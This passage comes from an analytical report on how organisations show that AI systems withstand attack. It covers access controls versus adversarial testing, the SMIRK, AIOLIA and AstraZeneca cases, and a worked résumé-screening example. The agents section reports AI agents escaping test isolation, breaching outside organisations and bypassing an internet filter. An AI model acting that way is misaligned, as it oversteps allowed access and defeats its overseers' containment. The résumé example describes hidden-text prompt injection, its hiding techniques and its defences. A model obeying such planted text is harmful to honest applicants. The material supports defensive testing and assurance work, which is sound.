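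Logs help only if an insider's attack looks different from ordinary work. In one of Nguyen and Husain's scenarios, a single request combined private data from two offices to build a profile of someone. A legitimate request could look the same, so they had the system flag it for a person to review rather than block it. The simulation also doesn't show that access controls stop insiders. An insider's attempts to export records in bulk failed 96 per cent of the time without controls, because most models refused the request, and 81 per cent of the time with all the controls in place. The researchers treat that drop as random variation.

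Controls on files also can't stop people from sharing what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and notes that some of this could leak in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An employee who knows how a bank's fraud detector works could tell a criminal which transactions it tends to miss, without copying any files.

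### Agents that act outward

Perimeter controls are usually designed to stop threats from outside. An AI agent can be a threat from inside, because it runs there with valid credentials and may be able to reach other systems. In 2026, OpenAI reported that agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI later reported that an agent in training had bypassed a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

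On the access side, the operator can respond by controlling outgoing connections as strictly as incoming ones. The operator can block all connections except those on a short list, give the agent credentials that expire after each task, and check every action against the agent's permissions. A person can also approve actions that would be hard to undo, such as payments, before the agent takes them.

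An agent that can't connect to anything is of little use, but any permitted connection may allow more than its operator intended. For example, an agent allowed to download software from a public site might be able to upload data there too. Human approval is also less reliable when people have to approve hundreds of actions a day.

An operator needs to know what access its agents have before it can restrict that access. According to Emerging Europe, only 46 per cent of organisations in IBM's 2026 study reported securing the credentials of machines and agents in their AI workflows. In the others, agents may have access that nobody remembers granting.

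## How do organisations meet the requirement in practice?

An organisation that has to say whether its AI system withstands attack can test the system, restrict access to it, or cite a certificate. The assessment of SMIRK, a car-braking system, relied mostly on a certificate.

### SMIRK and its certificate

SMIRK is a research prototype that brakes automatically when a pedestrian is in front of the car. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) went through ALTAI on behalf of an imaginary supplier, Company X, which is developing SMIRK for a carmaker. They worked out what such a supplier should do, but did not attack SMIRK or record a real company's answers.

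SMIRK first uses radar to look for an object that the car will hit within four seconds. If there is one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network finds one. Another program, the "safety cage", rejects images that look too different from the training data, and SMIRK then asks the driver to take over.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the risk of attacks, since sudden braking at high speed could be disastrous, but they found ALTAI's detailed questions about them "somewhat redundant" because ALTAI already asks about security certificates. In their plan, Company X gets SMIRK certified under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles that was still a draft at the time. They argue that certification "subsumes penetration testing". It would include security audits in which outside machine-learning experts look for data poisoning and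 model inversion. The carmaker would lead most of the security work because SMIRK relies on the car's internal network.

This reasoning assumes that the certificate covers the neural network as well as the electronics around it. Borg and colleagues explain why it might not. The car industry's main safety standard relies on methods such as code reviews, which work poorly for a trained neural network, and a security standard could have the same gap. This is presumably why they want machine-learning experts involved in the audits. With such audits, their argument is fairly good, because a reader would learn more from a certificate based on a thorough attack on the model than from a "yes" to ALTAI's question about red-teaming.

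It also assumes that the audits cover the right attacks. Borg and colleagues name poisoning and inversion but not evasion, which ALTAI lists in the same question. Evasion is the most obvious threat to a camera on a public road, since anyone can put something in front of it. SMIRK's design helps a little, because the radar has to detect an object before the car will brake, so a picture of a pedestrian would not be enough. But an attacker could attach the picture to something solid. The safety cage might reject the image, or it might not if the attacker had designed the picture to get past both programs. Only a test would show how often this works. The carmaker's work on the network wouldn't help, since the attacker never touches it.

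Finally, the certificate has to apply to the version on the road. Borg and colleagues plan several versions of SMIRK. In one, Company X regularly sends cars an improved network. In a later one, each car retrains its own network every night, so two cars of the same model may soon behave differently. Company X would repeat its certification from time to time but can't do so every night. Borg and colleagues propose a good solution for accuracy, running automated tests on every newly trained network. Company X could add a set of attacks to those tests, though Borg and colleagues don't suggest this.

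They conclude that suitable safety and security certificates would be sufficient for ALTAI. This may well be true, given how little ALTAI requires for a "yes", but it wouldn't show that the certificates are enough to protect a pedestrian.

### AIOLIA's six use cases

AIOLIA, an EU-funded project launched in 2025, pairs academics with companies and other practitioners to turn ethical principles for AI into practical measures. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for six European use cases. The partners proposed 175 measures, 101 technical and 74 organisational.

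The partners in each use case chose their own principles, which Bayerl and colleagues then compared with ALTAI's seven requirements. The last column of the table gives examples from Bayerl and colleagues' summary of the measures.

| Use case | Principles the partners chose | Some measures that could help against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | Accountability, avoiding harm, transparency | Resilience testing, safeguards against misuse, access control |
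| Safety analysis of car software | Robustness and reliability, human oversight, avoiding over-reliance | Boundary testing, resilient architecture |
| Assessing how easily employees fall for phishing | Transparency, fairness, avoiding over-reliance | Monitoring of risk scores |
| Detecting harmful or illegal content | Accountability, fairness, freedom of expression | Restricted access to data |
| Virtual characters and personal assistants | Safety, privacy, autonomy, well-being | Jailbreak detection, content filtering, encryption, access control |
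| Deepfake therapy for grief and trauma | Avoiding harm, autonomy, accountability | Resilience testing, safeguards against misuse |

Only the partners who work on car software chose robustness as a principle. The others didn't necessarily think that security was unimportant, because each group chose just three or four principles and the project is about how AI affects human thought and behaviour. CORDIS's *Practical ethics for the AI age*, an official EU summary of the project, reports that the professional use cases emphasised accountability, transparency and non-bias, while the private ones focused more on safety, well-being and autonomy. ("Safety" here mainly means protecting users from harmful content.)

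Still, the chosen principles don't match the likely threats very well. People who spread terrorist propaganda have a strong incentive to alter a video until a detector misses it, yet the partners who work on such detectors chose accountability, fairness and freedom of expression. They may have tested their tools against altered videos without being able to say so. Bayerl and colleagues note that security practitioners couldn't share sensitive information, so this use case is particularly weak evidence of what practitioners do.

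In the phishing case, the system sends employees simulated phishing messages and estimates how likely each person is to fall for a real one. A criminal who stole the results would have a list of the easiest targets. Strict access controls are the right protection against this threat, since testing how the model handles altered inputs would not prevent the theft.

The car-software partners are developing a tool that suggests possible hazards to safety engineers. Their measures include boundary testing, which checks how a system behaves at the limits of what it should handle. For example, a tester might give the tool an unusually long or incomplete description of a braking system. But if the tool uses a language model, a dishonest supplier might hide an instruction in a technical document to make the tool leave out a hazard. A boundary test would probably miss this, because the document could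 be ordinary in every other way.

The partners who work on virtual characters are the most explicit about attackers. They name users who try to jailbreak the system as a challenge, and their measures include jailbreak detection and a series of responses that can end in a ban. But listing jailbreak detection as a measure doesn't show how many jailbreaks the detector catches, and Nasr and colleagues usually got past the filters they tested.

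### Who chose tests and who chose access controls?

AIOLIA's handbook gives adversarial testing and security audits as examples of technical measures. Bayerl and colleagues' summary of the principles linked to ALTAI's robustness requirement uses neither term, but it does include "robustness and resilience testing", which could mean tests against deliberate attacks, sensor failures or both. The summary describes each measure in only a few words, so the omission doesn't show that the partners rejected adversarial testing.

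Access controls are much easier to find, and Bayerl and colleagues list them among the measures that came up in several use cases. It is harder to tell who proposed them, because only the virtual-character partners chose privacy as a principle, but the table of privacy measures also includes access controls in medical and security settings.

These data controls mostly appear under privacy, as they do in ALTAI and in Borg and colleagues' assessment of SMIRK. In response to ALTAI's privacy questions, Company X encrypts its data, gives access only to trained staff, and logs who used the data and why. The same measures would make it harder for an intruder to poison the training data. An organisation that treats them only as privacy measures may not apply them to data without personal information, such as the synthetic images that Borg and colleagues use to train the first version of SMIRK. They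 consider that version free of privacy concerns, but somebody could still poison its training images.

One AIOLIA measure restricts access to people who understand the AI system's purpose and limits. This is a sensible way to prevent mistakes, but it does little against an attacker, who may understand the system very well.

### From the use cases to a portfolio

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a training course based partly on these use cases. The course teaches people to choose from a portfolio of 119 measures, arranged by ALTAI's requirements. The portfolio resulted from the partners' proposals, several rounds of internal review, and trial sessions.

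It has no heading for resilience to attack, and none of its measures mentions adversarial testing. Prégent and Grinbaum divide ALTAI's second requirement into two parts. The part on human safety has 17 measures, many of them about harmful content and the people who moderate it. The part on robustness and reliability has five:

- The system displays how confident it is in its suggestions.
- Its design has layers and spare components.
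- The organisation identifies possible failures and reduces the risks.
- The system keeps logs from which outsiders can reconstruct a decision.
- The organisation can trace where its data came from and what happened to them.

Some of these five measures would help against attackers. For example, if a company discovers that one of its data suppliers has been selling poisoned examples, it can use its records to find and remove those examples. But an organisation could put all five measures in place without asking whether anyone might want the system to fail.

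Two other measures come closer to the requirement. Measure 43, under safety, is to have ways to "prevent misuse and attempts to circumvent safeguards", which covers jailbreaks. Measure 60, under privacy, is to protect data from unauthorised access, loss or misuse. Neither calls for checking how well the protection works. The portfolio also includes independent audits, but these cover the organisation's safety policies, so an auditor could approve a policy on jailbreaks without attempting a jailbreak.

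The gap is odd because the course also has a checklist for spotting problems, and its first question on robustness is "Are there cybersecurity safeguards against adversarial attacks?" A trainee who answers "no" won't find a solution in the portfolio for, say, an altered image. Prégent and Grinbaum would reply that the portfolio is deliberately incomplete and that they encourage people to write their own measures. That is reasonable for an experienced security engineer but a poor substitute for a beginner, because knowing what to do about a problem is harder than knowing it exists, and the portfolio is supposed to help with the harder part.

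Trainees can usually choose no more than eight measures, so that they learn to set priorities. In one exercise, they review a fictional system that reads chest X-rays. If the AI is more than 95 per cent confident that a scan is healthy, it drafts a report that the radiologist can accept with one click. The screen shows no highlighted regions for these scans. Someone who altered a scan so that the AI classified it as healthy with high confidence would therefore also make a person less likely to notice. The exercise doesn't mention attackers, and it includes plenty of other problems, such as patients seeing a report before a doctor has spoken to them, so a group could easily use all eight choices without considering an attack.

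### A company with principles of its own

Some companies write their own principles instead of using ALTAI. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes 12 months of observing one such company, the drug maker AstraZeneca, as it prepared for and went through an independent ethics audit. One of AstraZeneca's principles is that it uses data and AI systems "designed to be secure". A separate principle on accountability mentions testing as a way to anticipate and limit unwanted consequences.

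"Designed to be secure" describes what the developers intended, and they could meet it with a login, an attack test or both. AstraZeneca lets each part of the business develop its own way of governing AI as long as this fits the principles, so two departments could make the same promise and protect their models very differently. Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were familiar management problems, including applying the same standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover, and measuring actual outcomes. All three matter for security. If an audit leaves out a model, for example, a good result is not evidence that the model is secure.

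### What practitioners report

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects at work.

The professionals suggested both main approaches when asked how they would protect such systems. One recommended "hiring attackers to attempt to break the system", and another wanted machine-learning teams to work with people who carry out and defend against simulated attacks. Two others thought companies could avoid attacks by following basic security practices, and one stressed encryption.

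Eight of the 12 people had experience with neural networks and said which attack on them they thought most fitting. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering of the model. This ranking is almost the reverse of how easy the attacks are to carry out, since altering an input usually takes far less access than poisoning. Companies that share this view may put too much effort into guarding their data and too little into testing the finished model, but eight people are far too few to show that companies do share it.

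Kakkad and colleagues also found a statistically significant relationship between people's concern about attacks on AI and their education and work experience in security (*p* = 0.017 and 0.035), but not in machine learning (*p* = 0.101 and 0.056). A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant.

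It is plausible that security people worry more about attacks, but this is weak evidence for it. The researchers report six such comparisons. If there were no real relationships and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Neither security result would pass. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is also tiny, and in a group of 12, one person's answer could move a result across the 0.05 threshold.

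The recruitment method also limits the results. The researchers advertised at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and to former students of their university, and picked 12 suitable people from the 24 who replied. Some answers may therefore be about three years older than the paper. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

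Earlier studies had more participants. Kumar and colleagues (2020), cited by Kakkad and colleagues, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues found, in a study with 72 participants, that practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because making the product work took priority. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to attacks on machine-learning systems, and to the tools for them, as a main obstacle. Bieringer and colleagues found that people in small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, which would explain why some of them, when asked about one, describe measures against the other.

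These findings agree, but Kumar and colleagues' interviews took place before ChatGPT made millions of people familiar with jailbreaks, so they are good evidence about 2020 and poor evidence about today.

Neither these studies nor the cases above can show what share of organisations attack their own models. If researchers asked a random sample of 12 companies and found none that did, as many as 22 per cent of all companies could still be doing so, because a sample of 12 would then include none of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Volunteers are not a random sample, so the true figure could be higher still. Survey respondents also describe their own work, and no one checks their answers. A manager who says that the company tests its models against attack may be thinking of a penetration test on the servers.

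### Why organisations choose as they do

Several of these sources suggest why access controls are the easier choice, but none compares organisations that tested their models with organisations that didn't.

One obstacle is a shortage of people who know how to attack a model. Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students, mostly specialists in information security, try two hacking puzzles. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it confused one kind of cookie with another. Almost all of the students had solved hacking puzzles before. Nine had learned about attacks on websites that way and nine about cryptography, but only one about attacks on machine learning. A company hiring from this group would therefore find it easier to get people who could test its web server than people who could test its model. The students had all volunteered as security or puzzle enthusiasts, so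 other students probably know even less.

Cost is another reason companies rely on ordinary security controls more than on realistic robustness tests. The AIOLIA partners who chose robustness describe such tests, including those with simulated cyberattacks, as expensive and time-consuming, and a company has to repeat them when its model changes. Extending logins and firewalls to an AI system costs comparatively little, because the company usually already has them for its other software. The professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' survey rated money as less important than ethics or convenience in decisions about security. That rating is weak evidence, because few people like to say that they put money before ethics, and the respondents may not control a budget.

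About two-thirds of the professionals expected security measures to affect the model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. Adversarial training does reduce accuracy, but requiring a login or testing the model doesn't, because neither changes the model. A company that avoids testing for fear of losing accuracy is confusing testing with adversarial training, which is only one way to repair the weaknesses a test finds.

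The car industry relies heavily on standards, so it is natural for a supplier to answer a new assessment question with a certificate it needs anyway. Borg and colleagues expect carmakers to start requiring assessments such as ALTAI from their suppliers. If a carmaker accepts the certificate as an answer to the questions about attacks, the supplier has little commercial reason to do more unless the carmaker asks for attack test results.

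The answers may also depend on who fills in the form. Prégent and Grinbaum tried out their course in 11 sessions with 432 people, including students, ethics reviewers, engineers and policymakers. Participants with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, whereas many engineers and AI researchers began with robustness and safety. The AIOLIA partners who studied the phishing system similarly predicted that data scientists would propose technical measures and lawyers would propose governance measures. These are informal impressions, and Prégent and Grinbaum didn't count each group's choices. If they are right, a legal department that completes ALTAI alone will tend to describe policies and access rights, and may never ask the engineers whether anyone has attacked the model.

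Adding an engineer doesn't entirely solve this. Prégent and Grinbaum observed that technical experts sometimes pick one striking problem and spend most of their time on it. An engineer fascinated by adversarial images could overlook that 30 former contractors still have access to the training data.

Organisations may also be reluctant to look for failures. According to Bayerl and colleagues, conversations about ethics can make companies defensive because they fear that the main purpose is to find faults. Finding faults is the main purpose of a red team. Unlike a new login system, it produces a list of the ways in which the system failed, and someone then has to decide whether to delay the product. Bayerl and colleagues found that industrial partners talked more easily about managing risks than about ethics, so a manager may accept a red-team test more readily as a way to avoid an expensive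 incident.

Published cases probably make testing look rarer than it is, because companies are reluctant to disclose the results. A company can safely announce that it encrypts its data and checks its users' identities, but publishing a successful attack before fixing the weakness would help the next attacker.

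## What would well-supported answers look like for one system?

The employer and test results in this section are invented. The employer receives 20,000 job applications a year. Each applicant uploads a document, a program extracts the text, and a language model bought from another company scores it against the job description. Recruiters read the top-scoring tenth and rarely look at the rest.

The most likely attacker is an applicant, who is allowed to send the system a document. An applicant can add white text on a white background, which the program extracts but a recruiter can't see. The text might be an instruction to the model to give a top score, or a list of skills the applicant doesn't have.

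Applicants do hide text in résumés, though estimates of how many vary widely. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) reports that researchers found hidden text in at least 1 per cent of about 200,000 résumés from one hiring platform. According to Entrepreneur, the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds it in about 10 per cent of the résumés it scans with AI, and the hiring-software company Greenhouse in 1 per cent. But Fortune (2025) reports that 41 per cent of US job seekers in a Greenhouse survey admitted to using hidden text. Some may have tried it once in dozens of applications, so the survey is a poor guide to how many résumés contain it.

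Hidden text isn't always an attack either. The Russian news report *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026) notes that some applicants may have used a template that already contained the text, and that the researchers had no data on whether it changed any hiring decision. The example assumes that 2 per cent of applications are hostile.

### Guiding questions for recruitment systems

Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 15 will apply to this system from December 2027. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build such systems. Punzi and colleagues wrote the questions with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

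Their questions on attacks fit the example much better than ALTAI's. The company has to say whether it has protocols for white text in applications, which techniques protect the model against adversarial attacks, whether access controls prevent unauthorised use, and whether the logs would allow an investigation after an incident. It also has to say how often it runs penetration tests for AI-specific weaknesses and who is responsible for them. Most usefully, it has to name a measure of cybersecurity, set a threshold and justify it.

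Companies can still answer some of the questions with just "yes". One of the suggested techniques, adversarial training, is of little use to an employer that can't retrain its supplier's model, but the employer can clean up the text before it reaches the model. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the questions in user studies, so it is unknown whether companies that answer them end up with safer systems.

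### Access controls only

Suppose the employer relies on perimeter controls and authentication. It could answer ALTAI's six questions like this:

| Question | Answer | Evidence to inspect | Attack still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause harm? | Yes, an intruder could change rankings or copy applicants' data | The risk assessment | Hidden text, which the assessment leaves out |
| Is it certified? | Yes, under ISO/IEC 27001 | The certificate and its scope | Attacks on the model, which the auditors didn't examine |
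| How exposed is it? | Very little, because only recruiters can log in | The list of accounts and a network diagram | Any applicant can send text to the model |
| Are there protective measures? | Yes: a firewall, two-step login, roles and logs | Settings, logs and records of closed accounts | Hidden text in a valid document |
| Was there a red-team or penetration test? | Yes, of the servers and the upload page | The testers' report | Hostile applications, which the testers never sent |
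| How long will updates last? | Three years | The notice to recruiters | Weaknesses in the model that a software update doesn't repair |

A reviewer could confirm nearly everything in this table without learning anything about the most likely attack. The answer on exposure is the worst of the six because it counts only people who log in and leaves out 20,000 people who send documents.

The controls are still worth having. Someone with a stolen recruiter's password could rewrite every ranking, whereas a dishonest applicant usually improves only one.

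The employer could also require applicants to open an account and limit how often they apply. That would do little here, since applicants don't see their scores and so learn almost nothing from repeated attempts. If the supplier sells the same model to the public, applicants can test different versions of their application on it, then apply once with the best one.

### Adversarial testing only

Suppose the employer instead spends its money on attacking the system. Its testers first have to define a successful attack. In *ResumeShield*, a benchmark of invented résumés, Barach (2026) counts an attack only if it changes the screening outcome. For this employer, an attack succeeds if it moves an application into the top tenth.

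The testers take 300 applications that ranked too low and add hidden instructions to each. They vary how the instructions are hidden, as Barach does with nine techniques, including zero-size text, comments in the file and invisible characters. They then score each application with and without the instructions. Because a language model can score the same application differently twice, they also rescore the unaltered applications to see how many move up by chance.

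In the first round, 36 of the 300 attacks succeed. The developers make the program discard text that a person couldn't see on the page. The testers then write 300 new documents, in case the fix works only on the old ones, and all 300 attacks fail.

| Question | Answer | Evidence to inspect | Attack still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause harm? | Yes, an applicant could displace someone better qualified | The risk assessment | An intruder who changes many rankings at once |
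| Is it certified? | No | None | Ordinary break-ins |
| How exposed is it? | Highly, because every applicant can send text to the model | The threat model, which covers only applicants | Theft of recruiters' passwords |
| Are there protective measures? | Yes, the program discards invisible text | The code, and test results before and after the repair | Someone with access who switches the filter off |
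| Was there a red-team or penetration test? | Yes, 300 documents without a success | The documents, their scores and the test date | Hidden lists of skills, which nobody tested |
| How long will updates last? | Three years, with a new test for each model version | The notice and the test schedule | Tampering between tests |

The developers could have tried other repairs, but published results differ on how well these work. Barach marks off the applicant's text and tells the model to treat it only as data. This stopped every attack in his benchmark, whereas 16.7 per cent still succeeded against filters alone. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models and found that a defence written into the prompt helped much less. It reduced the success rate of attacks in a file's metadata from 37.8 to 26.4 per cent for one model, and the success rate of attacks at the end of the résumé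 from 53.8 to only 51.2 per cent for another.

Barach's perfect result deserves some suspicion because he designed both the defence and the test, and because Nasr and colleagues broke similar defences with attacks adapted to them. The employer can't settle the matter by reading papers, so it has to test its own system.

### What a clean test means over a year

After 300 failed attacks, the success rate could still be about 1 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule. The number of manipulated applications that reach recruiters in a year could therefore be as high as:

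20,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 4

If 1 per cent of applications were hostile, the figure would be two instead of four, and at ManpowerGroup's 10 per cent it would be 20.

The testers also made a more serious mistake by using only documents that contain instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), the study that Kingery describes, found that over 90 per cent of hidden insertions were only data, such as lists of skills. If the same is true of the employer's applicants, about 360 of its 400 hostile documents are of a kind that nobody tested. If a fifth of those succeed, 72 manipulated applications would reach recruiters rather than four. The filter should remove hidden skills as well as hidden instructions, but the employer won't know whether it does until it has tested another 300 documents.

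A stronger login for recruiters leaves the figure of four unchanged, because the attackers never log in as recruiters. Human review can reduce it, and the law firm Mintz (2026) calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard against this kind of manipulation. That is a lawyer's opinion, not a measured effect, but the employer can measure the effect by adding 20 manipulated applications to those the recruiters review.

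Suppose the recruiters reject 15 of the 20 documents. The best estimate is then that one of the four successes would survive review. With such a small sample, though, the recruiters' true detection rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent, so between 0.4 and 2 successes would survive. The rate may also fall once recruiters come to trust the ranking. Punzi and colleagues ask what the system's design does to prevent this, for example whether more than one person reviews each case.

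Reviewing the top tenth also can't help the honest applicants. Each manipulated application that gets into the top tenth pushes out another, which the recruiters then never read. The employer would have to review a random sample of the lower-ranked applications too.

### Both together

With access controls, 600 test documents (300 with hidden instructions and 300 with hidden skills) and human review, the employer can give much better answers:

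| Question | Answer | Evidence to inspect | Attack still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cause harm? | Yes, up to about four manipulated applications a year could reach recruiters, and an intruder could change every ranking | The risk assessment and its calculations | A trick that works and that applicants share online |
| Is it certified? | Yes, but only the servers and logins | The certificate and its scope | Poisoning of the supplier's model |
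| How exposed is it? | Highly to applicants, much less to outsiders without an account | The threat model and the list of accounts | Employees who misuse their access |
| Are there protective measures? | Yes: access controls, a filter for invisible text, and human review | Settings, logs, code and the recruiters' results | Visible text written to sway the model |
| Was there a red-team or penetration test? | Yes, a penetration test of the servers and 600 hostile documents without a success | Both reports and the documents | Methods the testers didn't try |
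| How long will updates last? | Three years, with a new test after every major change | The notice, and a log of changes and tests | A change by the supplier that the employer doesn't notice |

Visible text is the hardest of these to deal with. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies self-promotion that adds no qualifications but aims to influence the model's ranking. A filter for invisible text won't catch it, and self-praise is normal in job applications, so the employer first has to decide how much of it counts as an attack.

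Access controls also make it more likely that a test result still applies. If any developer can edit the model's instructions, the employer may be using a different system from the one it tested. The tests in turn measure how often attacks succeed through the route that access controls have to leave open.

### Recording the result

The employer should record the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. One page is enough for a summary:

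| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Applicants who submit one document per job, can't see their scores and can practise on the same model |
| System version | Version of the model, its instructions, the text-extraction program and the cut-off for the top tenth |
| Test date | 14–18 September 2026 |
| Attempts | 300 documents with hidden instructions and 300 with hidden skills, nine hiding places, no successes |
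| Controls during the test | Filter for invisible text on, human review off |
| Remaining risk | Up to about four successes a year before human review; visible text not tested |
| Reasons to retest | A new model, new instructions or a changed filter; a successful attack; a newly published method; or six months since the last test |

Without the line on controls, a reader might wrongly assume that the result also holds with the filter off, or might lower the count of four successes to account for human review, even though the test already included it.

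For the last line, Punzi and colleagues suggest that replacing the underlying model with a new version may count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. They ask which checks the system must then pass, and whether the log records who made the change, when and why.

This is difficult if the supplier changes the model without telling its customers. The supplier also has information that the employer needs for its assessment. Under the AI Act, it must give authorities detailed documentation on request, but it only has to give a much shorter version to companies that build on its model. The employer therefore has little chance of ruling out poisoned training data. It can ask for a contract that guarantees notice of every change, though a single employer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

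### From a record to an assurance case

A record states what happened in a test. In an assurance case, which Zhou and Chen would like to see in place of ALTAI's checklist, the employer also has to explain why that result supports a claim about the system. The employer might claim that hidden text gets no more than five applications a year into the top tenth. The claim rests on three smaller ones, each with its own evidence:

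- At most 2 per cent of applications contain hostile hidden text. The evidence is the filter's log.
- At most 1 per cent of these succeed. The evidence is the test record.
- The system in use is the one the testers attacked. The evidence is the access log, plus digital fingerprints of the program and the instructions.

The argument is the multiplication above, which gives four successes, one fewer than the limit.

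A reviewer can now challenge each step. For example, the filter's log counts only the hidden text that the filter detects, so the true share may be higher. The claim fails if that share exceeds 2.5 per cent, because 20,000 × 0.025 × 0.01 is five. The employer therefore knows to monitor that share, which it would not learn from a "yes" on a form. It can still choose claims and evidence that make the system look good, so it should also have to state the best reason to think the claim is false. In this case, the reason would be that its testers tried only methods they already knew.

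The reviewer should preferably come from outside the organisation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. It defines auditability as the features of a system and its organisation that make an audit possible, such as access to data and logs. In the example, the reviewer should be able to pick 50 of the 600 documents and run them again.

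### Security in machine-learning documentation

Developers already have standard formats for describing models and data, but these have no section on security. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding one to model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose, data and performance. It would cover:

- how attractive and accessible the model is to attackers
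- where the training and evaluation data came from, and any protection against attacks through them
- measures that protect the model itself
- measures against extraction and inference attacks, such as query limits and logins
- whether anyone has tested the model's security, and the results

Appel would also add four questions to datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets: whether the data's purpose attracts attackers, what protection the developers applied, which attacks have succeeded, and whether there will be security updates.

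The proposal covers both access controls and tests, and unlike ALTAI it calls for the test results. It would help the employer most if the model's supplier adopted it, because the employer could then see how the model had performed under attack before buying it. The employer would still have to run its own tests on the finished system.

Appel acknowledges that published details may help attackers and that whoever fills in the section may not have the information. The employer could deal with the first problem by giving reviewers the full record and publishing only a summary that doesn't explain how the filter works. The second is harder to solve. In a study that Appel cites, fewer than half the models had a card, and developers had filled in the section on risks and limitations in fewer than a fifth of the cards. Developers could easily leave a security section blank just as often.

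Nobody yet knows whether the extra section would make models safer. Appel suggests that researchers test this by attacking systems with and without the new documentation and comparing success rates.

### The burden on small organisations

Punzi and colleagues list 488 guiding questions on 94 requirements. Answering them at 15 minutes each would take one person 122 hours, about three working weeks, before any testing. A company with 30 employees can't reasonably do this for a tool that sorts a few dozen applications a month. Verma and colleagues report that many AI developers already consider documentation time-consuming and unnecessary, so a form this long is likely to produce hurried answers.

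Only 21 of the 488 questions concern the part of Article 15 about attackers, however, and the amount of testing can depend on how much harm is possible. Suppose a small company receives 200 applications a year, of which four (2 per cent) are hostile. If it tests 30 documents and all the attacks fail, the success rate could still be about 10 per cent, ten times the large employer's figure. At that rate, though, only 0.4 attacks a year would succeed, compared with four at the large employer. One person could prepare the documents in a day or two and record the result on a single page. The company could also have someone read all 200 applications, so that no applicant's chances depend on the ranking alone.

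AESIA takes a similar approach to record-keeping. In its example of a system that decides on public aid, the provider is a small company where some people have several roles. The company uses an ordinary office program to list who may use which data, models and software, and shares the list on its internal wiki.

The number of people affected is a better guide to how much testing is needed than the number of employees. If a start-up with ten employees sells its ranking tool to 100 large employers, the tool may process two million applications a year, and 30 test documents would be far too few. Under the same assumptions, if 10 per cent of manipulation attempts succeeded, 4,000 manipulated applications would get through each year. The start-up can spread the cost of a thorough test over all its customers, who can ask for the test record before they buy.
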